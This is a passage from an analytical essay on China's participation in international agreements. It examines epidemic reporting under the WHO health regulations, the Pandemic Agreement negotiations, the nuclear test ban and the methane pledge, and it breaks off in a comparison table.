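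The medical work continued, with the government taking over the costs. The number of people on HIV treatment kept rising, and in 2021 WHO certified China free of malaria. Malaria programs had been a poor use of the Fund's money. In another article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Huang calculated that each malaria death prevented had cost about $5 million, even if the Fund was credited with preventing all of them.

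Community groups fared worse. In 2011 the Fund froze its payments to China for several months, partly because so little of the money reached these groups. Jia's *Changes in the Global Fund* describes how the grants had increased the number of these groups and set them against each other, which left them weak when the Fund withdrew. In 2015 the government set up its own fund for AIDS groups, but groups that depend on the government for money are less free to criticise it.

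China's disease surveillance improved more because of a crisis than because of donors. SARS, a severe pneumonia that began in southern China in late 2002, infected more than 8,400 people worldwide and killed 916. Government health spending in China almost doubled between 2002 and 2006. *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19* describes an online system that the government introduced in 2004 to let local hospitals report 37 diseases directly to national authorities. American government specialists also helped Chinese officials learn to inform the public during outbreaks, in a programme that ran from 2006 to 2017, according to *Progress in public health risk communication in China* (Frost, Li and colleagues, 2019). Much of this is useful against ordinary diseases every year, so China would benefit even without a new epidemic.

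Vaccine exports came much later. The Chinese National Health Commission's *78th World Health Assembly opens in Geneva* (2025) reports that China supplied 2.3 billion COVID-19 doses abroad. Chinese companies sold most of them and did not need the epidemic rules to do so.

The gain most closely tied to cooperation with WHO was the return of travel and trade. In April and May 2003, WHO advised travellers to avoid Guangdong, Beijing and several other places, without asking China's permission. The Asian Development Bank estimated that SARS cost China $6.1 billion, or 0.5 percent of its GDP. WHO lifted its advice on Guangdong on 23 May, after China had let investigators in and started publishing much higher case numbers. A government that wants visitors back has a strong reason to satisfy WHO once the world knows about an outbreak, but before then it can keep travel and trade going by saying nothing.

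### The duty to notify

The rules in force during SARS required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore broke no specific duty to notify WHO when it kept quiet about a new kind of pneumonia. In May 2003, before the outbreak ended, WHO's members resolved to revise the rules. The revised rules, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), cover dangerous events of any cause, even an unknown one.

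Under Article 6, as the Council of the EU reproduces it, a government must assess such events on its territory. It then has 24 hours to notify WHO of any that may become an international emergency, and must also report what it is doing about them. An annex sets out four questions for the assessment:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
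- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. For a few diseases, including SARS and any new type of human influenza, it must report even a single case. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not the first patient, so officials who put off assessing a cluster of cases also put off the deadline. The 2024 amendments, which WHO (2024) sent to governments that September, added a higher level of alert but kept the 24-hour limit.

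After a government notifies WHO of an outbreak, it must keep sending case numbers and laboratory results, but the regulations do not expressly require anyone to hand over virus samples or genetic sequences. If WHO hears of an outbreak from a doctor or a newspaper, it can ask the government to confirm it. WHO can also offer to send investigators, but the government can decline. There is no penalty for breaking the rules.

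In return, other countries are supposed to restrict travel and trade no more than the science justifies. Governments often ignore this rule, and China has too. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak it quarantined travellers from Mexico, and WHO asked it to justify the measure. Mexico threatened to retaliate and sent a plane to bring its citizens home. In early 2020 dozens of governments restricted travel from China against WHO's advice. Chinese leaders deciding whether to report an outbreak could not count on avoiding such restrictions.

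Accepting the regulations cost China little. They bind almost every country, and the main expense was the surveillance that China had already begun to build after SARS. If domestic gains explain the decision, we would expect China to act before the agreement. But fear of another SARS would also lead it to act early, and there is good evidence of that fear. Three senior health officials told Chan and colleagues in 2009 that SARS had shown the government how dangerous infectious disease could become. Three interviews are not many, but the government's behaviour supports them. In April 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao called a cabinet meeting on swine flu before China had reported a single case.

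China had other reasons to take WHO seriously. Chan and colleagues mention China's "loss of face" over SARS, its wish to look like a responsible state, and its interest in keeping Taiwan out of the organisation. In 2006 China successfully backed Margaret Chan, Hong Kong's health director during SARS, for WHO director-general. China had so little to lose by joining that any one of these motives could have been enough.

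### Who bears the cost of a report

News of an outbreak passes from a hospital to the city government, then to the province, to Beijing and finally to WHO. At each step, somebody can lose by passing it on. City officials who do so face questions from their superiors, cancelled events and empty hotels. Most clusters of pneumonia die out, so an official who keeps quiet about one usually loses nothing.

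Suppose an early warning is worth 100 to China and does 5 in harm to a city through lost business and damaged careers. Under the decision rule, China should report. But the officials who have to send the warning receive very little of the benefit and bear most of the harm. Any duty to report one's own failures has this problem, including a duty to report AI incidents.

National leaders have more to gain from early warnings than local officials do, because they are responsible for the whole country. In April 2003, during the SARS outbreak, they dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing for negligence. The next year they introduced an online reporting system meant to bypass local officials. But officials may also learn from dismissals that an outbreak can end their careers, which gives them a reason to hope a small one goes away rather than report it.

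Beijing can also suffer when news of an outbreak reaches other countries. The news can undermine the Communist Party's image as a competent government, invite foreign blame, and reduce trade. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* attributes China's silence over SARS to fear of political and economic consequences. It adds that politics often slows disease reporting, so the problem is not unique to China.

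### SARS, H7N9 and COVID-19

Three outbreaks show how China behaved as these costs changed. H7N9 is a bird flu virus that first infected people in 2013.

| | SARS | H7N9 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient fell ill | 16 November 2002 | 19 February 2013 | About 1 December 2019 |
| Authorities detected the problem | January 2003 | Late March 2013 | 27 December 2019 |
| WHO learned of it | About 10 February 2003 | 31 March 2013 | 31 December 2019 |
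| First full genetic sequence published | 12 April 2003, in Canada | 31 March 2013 | 11 January 2020 |
| Outside investigators reached the area | 3 April 2003 | April 2013 | 20 January 2020 |

WHO received its first information about SARS 86 days after the first known patient, compared with 40 days for H7N9 and about 30 for COVID-19. *Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* argues that China improved each time by this measure, and that other countries then wasted the warning they got. However, the measure combines the time doctors need to notice a new disease, which better laboratories shorten, with the time officials spend deciding whether to report it.

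Officials caused much of the delay with SARS. According to Chan and colleagues' chronology, Guangdong officials were investigating strange pneumonia cases in January but did not inform Beijing until 8 February. On 14 February the health ministry told WHO that the disease was under control. A week later an infected traveller from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and the virus began to spread around the world. The health minister accepted a WHO mission in mid-March, but it did not get into Guangdong for another three weeks.

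Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, told *Time* magazine on 8 April 2003 that the government was hiding SARS cases in Beijing. On 20 April the government raised its count for the city about ninefold. WHO had already warned travellers away from Guangdong, so silence could no longer protect the province's trade.

China handled H7N9 far better than SARS. It notified WHO within days of identifying the virus, and Chinese scientists released genetic sequences the same day. A joint team of Chinese and WHO experts investigated in April. Officials also published much more about individual patients than they had during SARS, according to *Accuracy of epidemiological inferences based on publicly available information*. Most people in the focus groups described in *Perceptions on the risk communication strategy* thought the government had been open, though two participants in Hangzhou complained that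 patients had been dying for almost a month before the announcement. Laboratories had not yet identified the virus for most of that month.

*Early responses to H7N9 in southern Mainland China* attributes the openness partly to criticism over SARS. But H7N9 was also much easier to be open about. Governments must always report a new human flu virus, so China did not have to decide whether to report this one. People mostly caught it from poultry and seldom from each other, and WHO advised no restrictions on travel or trade. The poultry business suffered when Shanghai closed its live poultry markets, but the country as a whole did not risk losing travel and trade.

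COVID-19 was a harder test. Hospital doctors in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia to a district health office on 27 December 2019. On 31 December the city's health commission posted a notice on its website. According to WHO's timeline, its Beijing office found the notice online, although several accounts say that China reported the outbreak to WHO that day. WHO asked for details on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied them on 3 January, when there were 44 known cases.

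Those dates alone would be a respectable record for a new disease, but officials damaged that record by withholding information. Local authorities reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues online. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 5 January, but nobody published the sequence until 11 January, when a Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen released it without official permission. The next day, the health authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification", and the government shared sequences with WHO.

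Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 for several days in mid-January, while Hubei's provincial legislature held its annual session. By 19 January the count had reached 198. *Overcoming COVID-19 in China despite shortcomings of the public health system* describes most official activity in these weeks as confidential, but argues that there were too few patients for officials to see a public health threat.

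That may be true of late December, but not of mid-January. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a private teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS and that the virus might be spreading between people. The Associated Press later obtained a record of the call. Also on 14 January, WHO passed on China's preliminary finding that there was no clear evidence of such spread. The private statement was far more alarming, though the two do not quite contradict each other. The public did not learn that people were infecting each other until 20 January, when the respiratory specialist Zhong Nanshan announced it.

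The mayor of Wuhan said on state television that month that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. The reforms after SARS had helped news of an outbreak reach the central government but had not given anyone below that level the right to publish it.

Access for investigators followed a similar pattern. WHO staff visited Wuhan on 20 and 21 January 2020, and a larger international mission came in February. A team studying the origin of the virus arrived only on 14 January 2021, after months of negotiation, and China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase that July. In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on origins reported that China had still not provided hundreds of early viral sequences or details of biosafety at Wuhan's laboratories. By then the information could no longer protect Chinese people from that outbreak, and it might have shown that someone in China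 was to blame.

Domestic gains could therefore explain China's decision to join, but fear of disease could explain it equally well. Domestic gains also explain the laboratories and the surveillance. They are a poor explanation for the delays in reporting if China is treated as a single decision-maker. An epidemic harms the country far more than a few weeks of lost tourism, so a government that added up China's gains and losses would have wanted every city to report outbreaks promptly. The delays make sense only if the people deciding were protecting themselves or the Party.

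The prediction fails even after accounting for whether officials recognized the threat. By 14 January 2020, national health officials were worried enough to prepare the provinces, but the public received no warning for another six days. Concern for reputation encouraged openness about H7N9 after the shame of SARS, but it encouraged secrecy about COVID-19 because of the prospect of blame.

### The Pandemic Agreement

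WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. China supported the agreement but had not joined the leaders who first called for a treaty in 2021.

In *China and the WHO pandemic treaty*, Huang, Jiang and Kumah transcribed everything the Chinese delegates said in recordings of the negotiations up to October 2023. China wanted WHO to investigate outbreaks only with the consent of the country concerned, and it opposed "invasive" checks on compliance. It also asked for countries that report new diseases to be protected from stigma. One draft said that governments should not let activities under their control damage other states. China proposed instead that they "should duly consider the interests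 of other countries".

In an interview with Xinhua, the Chinese negotiator Hu Guang credited China with narrowing what countries must monitor and making the agreement less burdensome to carry out (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Official from China's National Disease Control and Prevention Administration responds to media*). These positions fit a government that expects to be the one reporting outbreaks, but they are also common among developing countries, many of which have no outbreak to hide.

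The day the agreement passed, China pledged $500 million to WHO over five years. Caixin's *$500 Million Pledge Makes China Top WHO Donor After U.S. Withdrawal* (2025) reported that this would make it the largest state donor. The U.S. withdrawal had left WHO short of money and given China a chance to gain influence. The pledge shows that China's cooperation did not depend on the United States, but giving money is easier than sharing information about an outbreak.

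No country can join the WHO Pandemic Agreement yet. It opens for signature only after WHO members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and it takes effect 30 days after 60 countries ratify it, as Xinhua's *WHO chief calls for deal on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system* (2026) explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would reserve 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO and donate at least half of that share.

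China submitted its own proposals for the annex in 2025. They begin with states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. Basic data would be open to all, but "high-risk" data would go only to accredited laboratories after a review. The country that supplied a pathogen would get priority access to the resulting products and a chance to take part in the research. China also wanted a short list, limited to pathogens that spread easily, cause severe disease and have no effective treatment or vaccine. A country often cannot know in the first weeks whether a new virus meets those conditions.

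Another proposal would make a manufacturer's access to pathogen information depend on whether its home country had joined the agreement. Health Policy Watch's *China Ties Manufacturers’ Access to Pathogen Information to Host Country’s Commitment* describes this as partly a dig at the United States. The proposal would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which once put pressure on China itself. China also has its own manufacturers to protect, since they would owe vaccines and perhaps annual fees. In its proposals, China questions whether the fees are necessary and asks for a study of their possible harm.

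The main dispute is over control of pathogen data. African governments want countries to keep their data and release them only to companies that have signed a contract with WHO. The European Union prefers a looser system built on existing databases, and has objected to a "transactional approach". *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) lists China among the 33 members of the Group for Equity, an alliance of mostly developing countries. Indonesia, speaking for the group in September 2026, said that the benefits countries receive for sharing pathogens should be clear and agreed in advance (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

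WHO members missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. They still had no consensus when a ninth round of talks opened on 2 November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that governments still aimed to finish by May 2027.

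Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that countries were still negotiating in September even what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen. If China gets the terms it wants, it would be rewarded for handing over a new virus, as it was not in January 2020. But the reward would go to the country, while officials in the city where an outbreak began would still be blamed first.

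## Rival explanations and hard cases

China's leaders may have joined agreements on shared threats for reasons other than domestic gains. They may have come to fear the danger, wanted other governments to think well of China, or held out until others offered better terms. The outcome may also have depended on which groups inside China could shape the decision. The ozone, climate and disease cases do little to test these explanations against domestic gains, because China had something to gain at home in all three. Two other cases are more useful. In 1996 China signed a ban on nuclear tests that limited its own weapons and brought few local benefits. Since 2021 it has stayed out of the Global Methane Pledge, although cutting methane would bring some benefits at home.

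### Fear and reputation

Threat recognition works when leaders learn from new evidence and accept a burden they had refused before. The best example is SARS, which frightened the government into building a national system for detecting outbreaks. But leaders can believe in a danger and still leave the burden to others. Tang Xiaoyan's research helped bring Chinese observers to the ozone talks, but the ministries still waited for foreign money.

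A government that cares about its reputation may cooperate against a threat it does not fear. In *Social States*, Johnston examines China's behaviour in security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and asks why states cooperate when doing so does not serve their power. Ambrosetti (2009), reviewing the book, asks why a rising power would join arms control agreements that add nothing to its relative strength and may limit how it uses the strength it has.

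Johnston tests three possible answers. In mimicking, newcomers to an institution copy the other members before working out whether the behaviour suits them. In social influence, a government wants the other members' approval and fears their disapproval, but keeps its own view of the policy. In persuasion, its officials change their minds.

Persuasion makes officials recognize a threat, whereas social influence works through their concern for reputation, so the two should leave different evidence. Officials who have been persuaded should keep to the policy even when nobody is watching. A government that wants approval should cooperate most when refusing would leave it isolated, and should look for ways to cooperate that require little of it.

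A good reputation can also bring material rewards. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, link China's new openness to arms control in the early 1990s to its effort to restore its image after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. China also wanted a larger role in the world economy. If leaders cared about their image only because it attracted investment, reputation would be an indirect route to domestic gains. Johnston's claim is stronger because it covers cases where the material reward is small or missing.

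China refused to join the treaty banning landmines in 1997 despite foreign pressure, which counts against the view that it joins agreements to protect its reputation. Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, follow Johnston in attributing the refusal to the Chinese military, which wanted to keep using mines. They add that the government distrusted the treaty because campaign groups had helped to negotiate it. The United States, Russia and India also stayed out. Concern for reputation may therefore influence China mainly when a refusal would isolate it, which is a much narrower claim than that China wants to look responsible.

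### Bargaining power

In *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), Scott Kastner, Margaret Pearson and Chad Rector start from what China and other countries need from each other. In Weiss and Wallace's summary of the book, two variables determine whether China invests in a regime, demands changes to it or passively accepts it. The first is China's *outside option*, which is what it would have without the agreement. The second is whether China is *indispensable*, meaning that the agreement cannot work without it.

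The reasoning is easiest to follow by asking what would happen if China refused:

- If other countries could manage without China, its refusal would not worry them. China has little leverage, so it accepts the rules as they are and contributes little.
- If they need China, and China would do well enough without an agreement, it can hold out for concessions.
- If they need China, but China would also suffer badly if cooperation failed, its threat to walk away is not believable. It then has reason to invest its own money and effort.

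The best evidence comes from the ozone treaty, which needed China because China could keep making refrigerators for its own market if it stayed out. China held out and got the Multilateral Fund. By contrast, Weiss and Wallace describe China as slow to take an active role at the United Nations after 1971 and often willing to accept existing arrangements, as the theory would predict for a country with less influence.

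China's record on climate is harder for the theory to explain. China resisted limits at Copenhagen in 2009 but helped the agreement succeed in Paris in 2015. Other countries needed its cooperation both times, so its outside option must have changed. The obvious candidates are smog and the growth of clean industries, which made going without climate policy less attractive. The theory takes these domestic gains as given, and Kastner, Pearson and Rector acknowledge that their account "abstracts away from domestic political dynamics within China".

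Bargaining power therefore explains the terms on which China joins better than it explains why China wants to join. The ozone case requires both explanations, because the Fund was a side payment that China got by bargaining.

### Whose gain?

Weiss and Wallace argue that the strategic setting itself often depends on domestic politics. Their theory also has two variables. *Centrality* is how closely the government thinks an issue affects its own survival. They argue that since the late 1970s the Communist Party has based its claim to rule on nationalism, economic growth and public safety. An issue is central if people can readily connect it to one of these. *Heterogeneity* is how divided people and institutions inside China are over what the government should do.

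Their examples fall into four groups.

| | Little division | Deep division |
|---|---|---|
| **Central to survival** | Taiwan: the government insists on its position and resists pressure | Climate, internet control: the government invests in the issue, but carries out its policies unevenly |
| **Less central** | United Nations peacekeeping: the government is flexible | Weapons proliferation: the government cooperates, but some Chinese companies and agencies undermine it |

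The theory distinguishes between groups within China that gain and lose from a treaty, which writing about treaties often combines into a single national gain. Suppose exporters gain 12 from an agreement and coal provinces lose 10. Under the decision rule, China gains 2 and should join, but the provinces still lose 10 unless they are compensated. The government could take 10 from the exporters to compensate them in full, but this is hard to arrange, and Weiss and Wallace note that compensated groups keep the resources and the motive to lobby for more. If the government pays them less, the provinces may formally agree but keep burning coal.

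A small group can also decide the outcome when nobody else cares much. The army's wish to keep landmines mattered because few others in China had a stake in the treaty. On currency policy, by contrast, exporters who benefited from a cheap renminbi fought letting it rise, and the government had to offer them subsidies and other favours.

Division also explains why results differ from promises. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Chinese companies could earn carbon credits by claiming that a clean project would not have happened without them, so they could gain even if emissions did not fall. Weiss and Wallace describe Chinese firms and officials as skilled at gaming such claims, and cite a finding that more than 85 percent of the credit scheme's projects were unlikely to have produced real, additional emissions cuts.

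China's reversal on climate is the theory's best evidence. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began measuring fine particles and posting the results on Twitter every hour, over the Chinese government's objections. In October 2010 a reading exceeded the top of the scale, and the account posted "crazy bad", a label its programmers had written as a joke for such readings. A year later the embassy's readings exceeded the scale again while the city government reported only slight pollution. The property developer Pan Shiyi asked his online followers whether China should monitor fine particles, and more than 90 percent of 40,000 respondents agreed. The government added fine particles to its air quality standards in February 2012.

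Pollution became a central issue only when citizens could compare the official account with a pollution figure, and the government then had a stronger reason to limit coal. In 2018, as the economy slowed during the trade war with the United States, the government loosened its pollution rules again. *When Growth Stumbles, Pollute* (Du and Li, 2023) supports this part of the explanation with its finding that higher American tariffs worsened air quality in China.

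This theory partly refines the domestic-gains explanation by replacing the nation's total gain with gains weighted by power and by the leadership's fear of losing office. That makes it more realistic, but also easier to fit to any outcome. During China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization, the telecommunications ministry won protection for its industry by presenting foreign internet companies as a danger to sovereignty. Weiss and Wallace acknowledge that groups can change an issue's apparent centrality in this way. If analysts judge centrality by how firmly the government acted, the theory can never be wrong. Weiss and Wallace also write that heterogeneity has no straightforward relationship with cooperation, so the theory often predicts how difficult a negotiation will be but not whether China will join.

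### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. When negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994, China had carried out about 40 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve a large American lead in knowledge of how warheads behave. China's military scientists had deep reservations about the treaty. According to Gill and Medeiros, China's signature was the first time it agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons. Arnett, writing for the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, calls China's acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy.

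China kept testing nuclear weapons once or twice a year during the talks, according to *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013). The Soviet Union had stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France broke its moratorium in September 1995 for a last series of six tests, which ended in January 1996. After that, China was the only country still testing. It held its last announced test in July 1996, declared a moratorium and signed the treaty on 24 September.

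Foreign criticism grew as China became more isolated. In Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are near China's test site at Lop Nor, protesters gathered at Chinese embassies and all three governments complained formally. Non-nuclear states, including most of the developing world that China claimed to speak for, wanted the tests to end. When China announced its moratorium, it said it was partly responding to their appeal. Governments often say such things, but Gill and Medeiros also conclude that foreign opinion had an important influence on the decision. Johnston treats the test ban as a leading example of social influence, in which refusing to join an agreement becomes harder as more countries support it.

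The most promising evidence that domestic gains could explain China's signature instead comes from Japanese aid. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and in August it froze government grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. After China signed, Japan began negotiating a new package of loans worth about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 it said it would restore the grants.

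But China tested again in 1996, while the dispute over grants was still unresolved. The grants alone do not seem to have been enough to stop the tests. Most of Japan's official funding came as loans, which Japan considered suspending after the July test but did not. The loans could have mattered more if Chinese leaders feared losing them, but Gill and Medeiros treat Japan as one of several sources of pressure.

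China may also have hoped for technology. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion column, cites a New York Times report that the American defence secretary, William Perry, offered China computer simulations of nuclear tests in 1994 in return for its signature. If China received them, they would be a side payment meant to compensate directly for the security it gave up by signing. However, the column cites only an offer, and its author had assumed that China expected some technical breakthrough.

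*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary by Stanford University's CISAC of a study by the Chinese researcher Zou Yunhua, links the signature to another domestic reason, China's need for a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy. This explanation is too general to test, because almost any friendly act towards other countries could serve economic development in the same way, including joining the landmine treaty that China refused a year later.

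China's leaders may instead have seen the treaty as protection against other countries' weapons. Gill and Medeiros mention possible long-term gains in Chinese security, and a working ban would also have limited India, which had not yet tested a usable arsenal. China insisted that the treaty should not take effect until every country capable of testing, including India, had joined. Such protection would count as avoided harm rather than a domestic gain. But fear of other countries' weapons, as the main motive, does not easily explain why China worked to delay the ban. The Acronym Institute reports that China wanted no treaty before 1996 so that it could continue its own tests.

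China made a real concession by joining the treaty, but because of that delay it gave up much less than it would have in 1993. It finished its planned tests first and resisted intrusive inspections, though it did not get everything it wanted. Any member can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains. Arnett also judged that better missiles and aircraft had become more important to modern arsenals than better warheads.

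The condition about India has also kept the treaty from taking full legal force, because India refused to sign. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* blames China's stubbornness more than India. China had not ratified the treaty after twenty years, according to ADST's *Long Incomplete Road Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2016), and still had not by 2025. The United States has not ratified it either. Johnson wrote in 2013 that no signatory had tested since signing. American officials have since accused China of secret low-yield tests, which China denies.

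Reputation fits this record best. China signed when it was the last country testing, after it had reduced what it would lose by signing, and it has not ratified the treaty while the United States has not. Bargaining power explains the concessions China sought, but not why it accepted a text that, according to Zou, did not fully satisfy it. Weiss and Wallace's theory fits less well, because Chinese leaders saw nuclear weapons as a guarantee of sovereignty and a symbol of great-power status, which should have made the issue central and foreign pressure ineffective.

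The signature is a real exception to the domestic-gains explanation. The known payments look too small or too uncertain to outweigh the objections of China's own weapons scientists. Before signing, however, China took care to reduce the sacrifice this agreement required, so the case does not show that it would accept any burdensome agreement for the sake of its image.

### The Global Methane Pledge

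The United States and the European Union launched the Global Methane Pledge at the climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. Its members aim to cut the world's methane emissions by at least 30 percent between 2020 and 2030. The pledge is voluntary, sets no national targets and carries no penalty. Dimitar Gueorguiev, a political scientist at Syracuse University, noted at the time in Good Authority that China, the largest emitter, had not joined but had promised to look into the issue. China had still not joined by 2025.

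Cutting methane has some clear co-benefits. The gas causes explosions in coal mines, so draining it protects miners, and companies can burn what they collect as fuel. Methane also helps form ground-level ozone, which damages lungs and crops. But methane stays in the air for about a decade and spreads around the world, so most of the benefit from less ozone goes to other countries. The local gains are therefore smaller than those from burning less coal.

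China has acted on methane without joining the Global Methane Pledge. In November 2023 it published a national plan that covered mines, farms and waste but set no target for total methane emissions. Its 2035 climate target also covers methane. The narrow version of the domestic-gains explanation predicts that action at home will continue outside an agreement, as it has here.

China's refusal to join is harder to explain. If the co-benefits covered the cost of the cuts, signing a voluntary pledge would have added almost nothing to that cost and should have improved China's reputation. The co-benefits may cover only the easiest cuts. Much of the methane in mine ventilation air is too dilute to burn without special equipment, and cutting emissions from rice fields and cattle does not make mines safer. The pledge set no national targets, but its 30 percent global goal would have led other countries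 to expect large cuts from China, the biggest emitter.

China's leaders may also have disliked joining an initiative that Washington and Brussels had designed. Signing could raise China's reputation in Europe but weaken support for its leaders at home by making them look obedient to a rival. The decision rule counts only the reputation China gains abroad.

Bargaining power offers a simpler explanation. The pledge needed China's participation, but China lost no money or market access by staying out, and it was offered no fund like the one that had persuaded it to join the ozone treaty. Russia and India stayed out too, so China was not isolated as it had been over nuclear tests. The case is therefore weak evidence against the broad version, which does not predict that China would join for a small gain, but stronger evidence against the looser claim that China joins wherever someone can point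 to a local benefit.

### Foreign pressure and Chinese opinion

Gueorguiev reported survey evidence that foreign pressure can backfire. In polls for the China Policy Barometer, Chinese citizens supported climate action less when pollsters told them about international pressure or that the United States was doing more to protect the climate. The article in Good Authority does not give the size of the drop or the number of participants. It reports strong support for climate action in general, and that over 94 percent of Chinese people surveyed believe climate change is real.

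Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* describes two online polls from 2021 in more detail but does not report the climate question. The first, in April, had 3,358 participants, and the second, that autumn, had 2,764. Both samples were younger and better educated than the population, and about two-thirds of participants had a bachelor's degree.

Each participant read one of three randomly assigned statements. One said Western governments often criticise China over human rights, another said they criticise its economic policies, and the third mixed criticism with praise for reducing poverty. Participants wrote down how the statement made them feel, then answered questions about relations with the United States. Criticism over human rights made people more likely to think Western governments misunderstood China, but it had little effect on their willingness to consider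 cooperation. In both polls, about 87 percent thought arguments for future cooperation, including on climate, were at least possibly worth hearing. So Chinese people may resent foreign criticism without changing their broader views.

In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested the slightly different question of whether people lose interest in climate agreements when other countries fail to act. They surveyed 3,000 people in China and told randomly chosen groups about coal use in China, the United States, Britain or other countries. Each person then chose five times between two imaginary climate agreements that differed in cost, legal force and membership.

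News about other countries barely changed the Chinese respondents' choices. They preferred cheaper agreements with more members and stronger legal force, whatever they had read. One reason for caution is that the information was about coal, which people may want to cut to improve local air. Another is that most Chinese respondents who were shown that China's coal use had risen misunderstood the information, although excluding them did not significantly change the results.

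The later study *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) found that learning that other countries had cut their emissions increased support for further action at home. This is hard to reconcile with Gueorguiev's finding about stronger American action. The results may differ because news that others are making cuts suggests that the effort is shared, whereas news that a rival is doing better than China may sound like criticism.

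Rivalry can even increase support for climate policy. *Persuading the public* argues that the government can win support for costly carbon policies with nationalist messages about international competition. In *Climate race or collaboration*, Liu and Kuang (2024) ran an experiment with 331 people. They found that news presenting climate relations with the United States as a strategic contest increased nationalist feeling, which made people more willing to take part in climate activities. The sample is small, and saying one will join an activity is easier than paying for it. For technology, rivalry may instead reduce support for cooperation. Tan, in *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism*, reports that American protectionism reduced Chinese support for trade and had a similar effect on support for cooperation on technology.

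The government also influences which foreign pressure people hear about. Gruffydd-Jones argues that Chinese state media pass on selected foreign criticism of China's human rights record so that citizens think about defending the nation rather than about the abuses. A public backlash may therefore reflect a choice leaders have already made. Public opinion limits leaders, but they also help create it. The surveys cannot show how much public opinion affected any decision to join an agreement.

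These findings weaken the simplest form of the reputation argument. Foreign approval gives leaders a reason to join, but public demands from abroad can make joining look like giving in. In a more recent talk, summarised in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Weiss argues that pressure works best on issues that matter little to the Party's survival. On central but disputed issues, such as currency policy, pressure from many countries can strengthen one Chinese group against another. On Taiwan, pressure tends to harden Beijing's position.

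### What the cases can establish

The decision rule has six terms, but scholars have studied only about six of China's decisions in enough detail to test it. With so few cases, an analyst can choose values for the terms that fit every outcome. The decisions also influenced each other. China learned in the ozone talks that it could ask for money and made the same demand in the climate talks, so the two are not independent tests of the rule.

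Most of the cases are also successes, because people who hope that China will cooperate on a new danger tend to study the agreements it joined. Even if China had domestic gains in every one of those agreements, this would be little evidence that the gains explain why it joined, unless it lacked them in agreements it refused. Refusals such as the one over methyl bromide are therefore especially useful. In that case the country, the treaty and the danger stayed much the same while costs and trade rules changed, which makes it easier to see what affected China's decision.

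Chinese leaders' public statements are a poor guide to their motives because they speak to different audiences. At home, they justified the 2013 clean-air plan by citing health and stability. Abroad, they justified the 2014 carbon pledge by citing the threat to humanity. Both reasons could have been sincere. Records of disagreement inside the government, such as the industrial ministries' objections to the ozone treaty, are more useful because officials arguing with one another over a budget have less reason to try to impress foreigners.

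The domestic-gains explanation is also hard to test, because almost any policy brings a gain that someone can name afterwards. A defender of the explanation could say that China signed the test ban for Japanese loans, a calmer region or the money it saved on tests. To test the explanation, an analyst has to specify who would gain, roughly how much, and how leaders knew about the gain when they decided. The gain also has to be large compared with what China gave up by joining. Japanese grants meet the first of these conditions but probably not the last.

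The table compares what each explanation would have predicted. "Domestic gains" here means the broad version of that explanation. An asterisk marks a prediction that differs from the domestic gains prediction, and "unclear" means the explanation fits either outcome. The epidemic rules have no asterisks because every explanation predicts that China would accept them.

| Case and outcome | Domestic gains | Threat recognition | Reputation | Bargaining power | Domestic structure |
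|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol:** joined in 1991, after the Fund's creation | Join once payment and trade cover the cost | Join without waiting for payment* | Join early, with other developing countries* | Hold out for payment, then join | Join once the main ministries' objections are met |
| **Peak in carbon emissions:** no promise in 2009, promise in 2014 | Promise once leaders value cleaner air more | Promise once leaders expect more climate damage* | Promise in 2009, under heavy pressure* | Hold out for better terms* | Promise once smog threatens the Party's standing |
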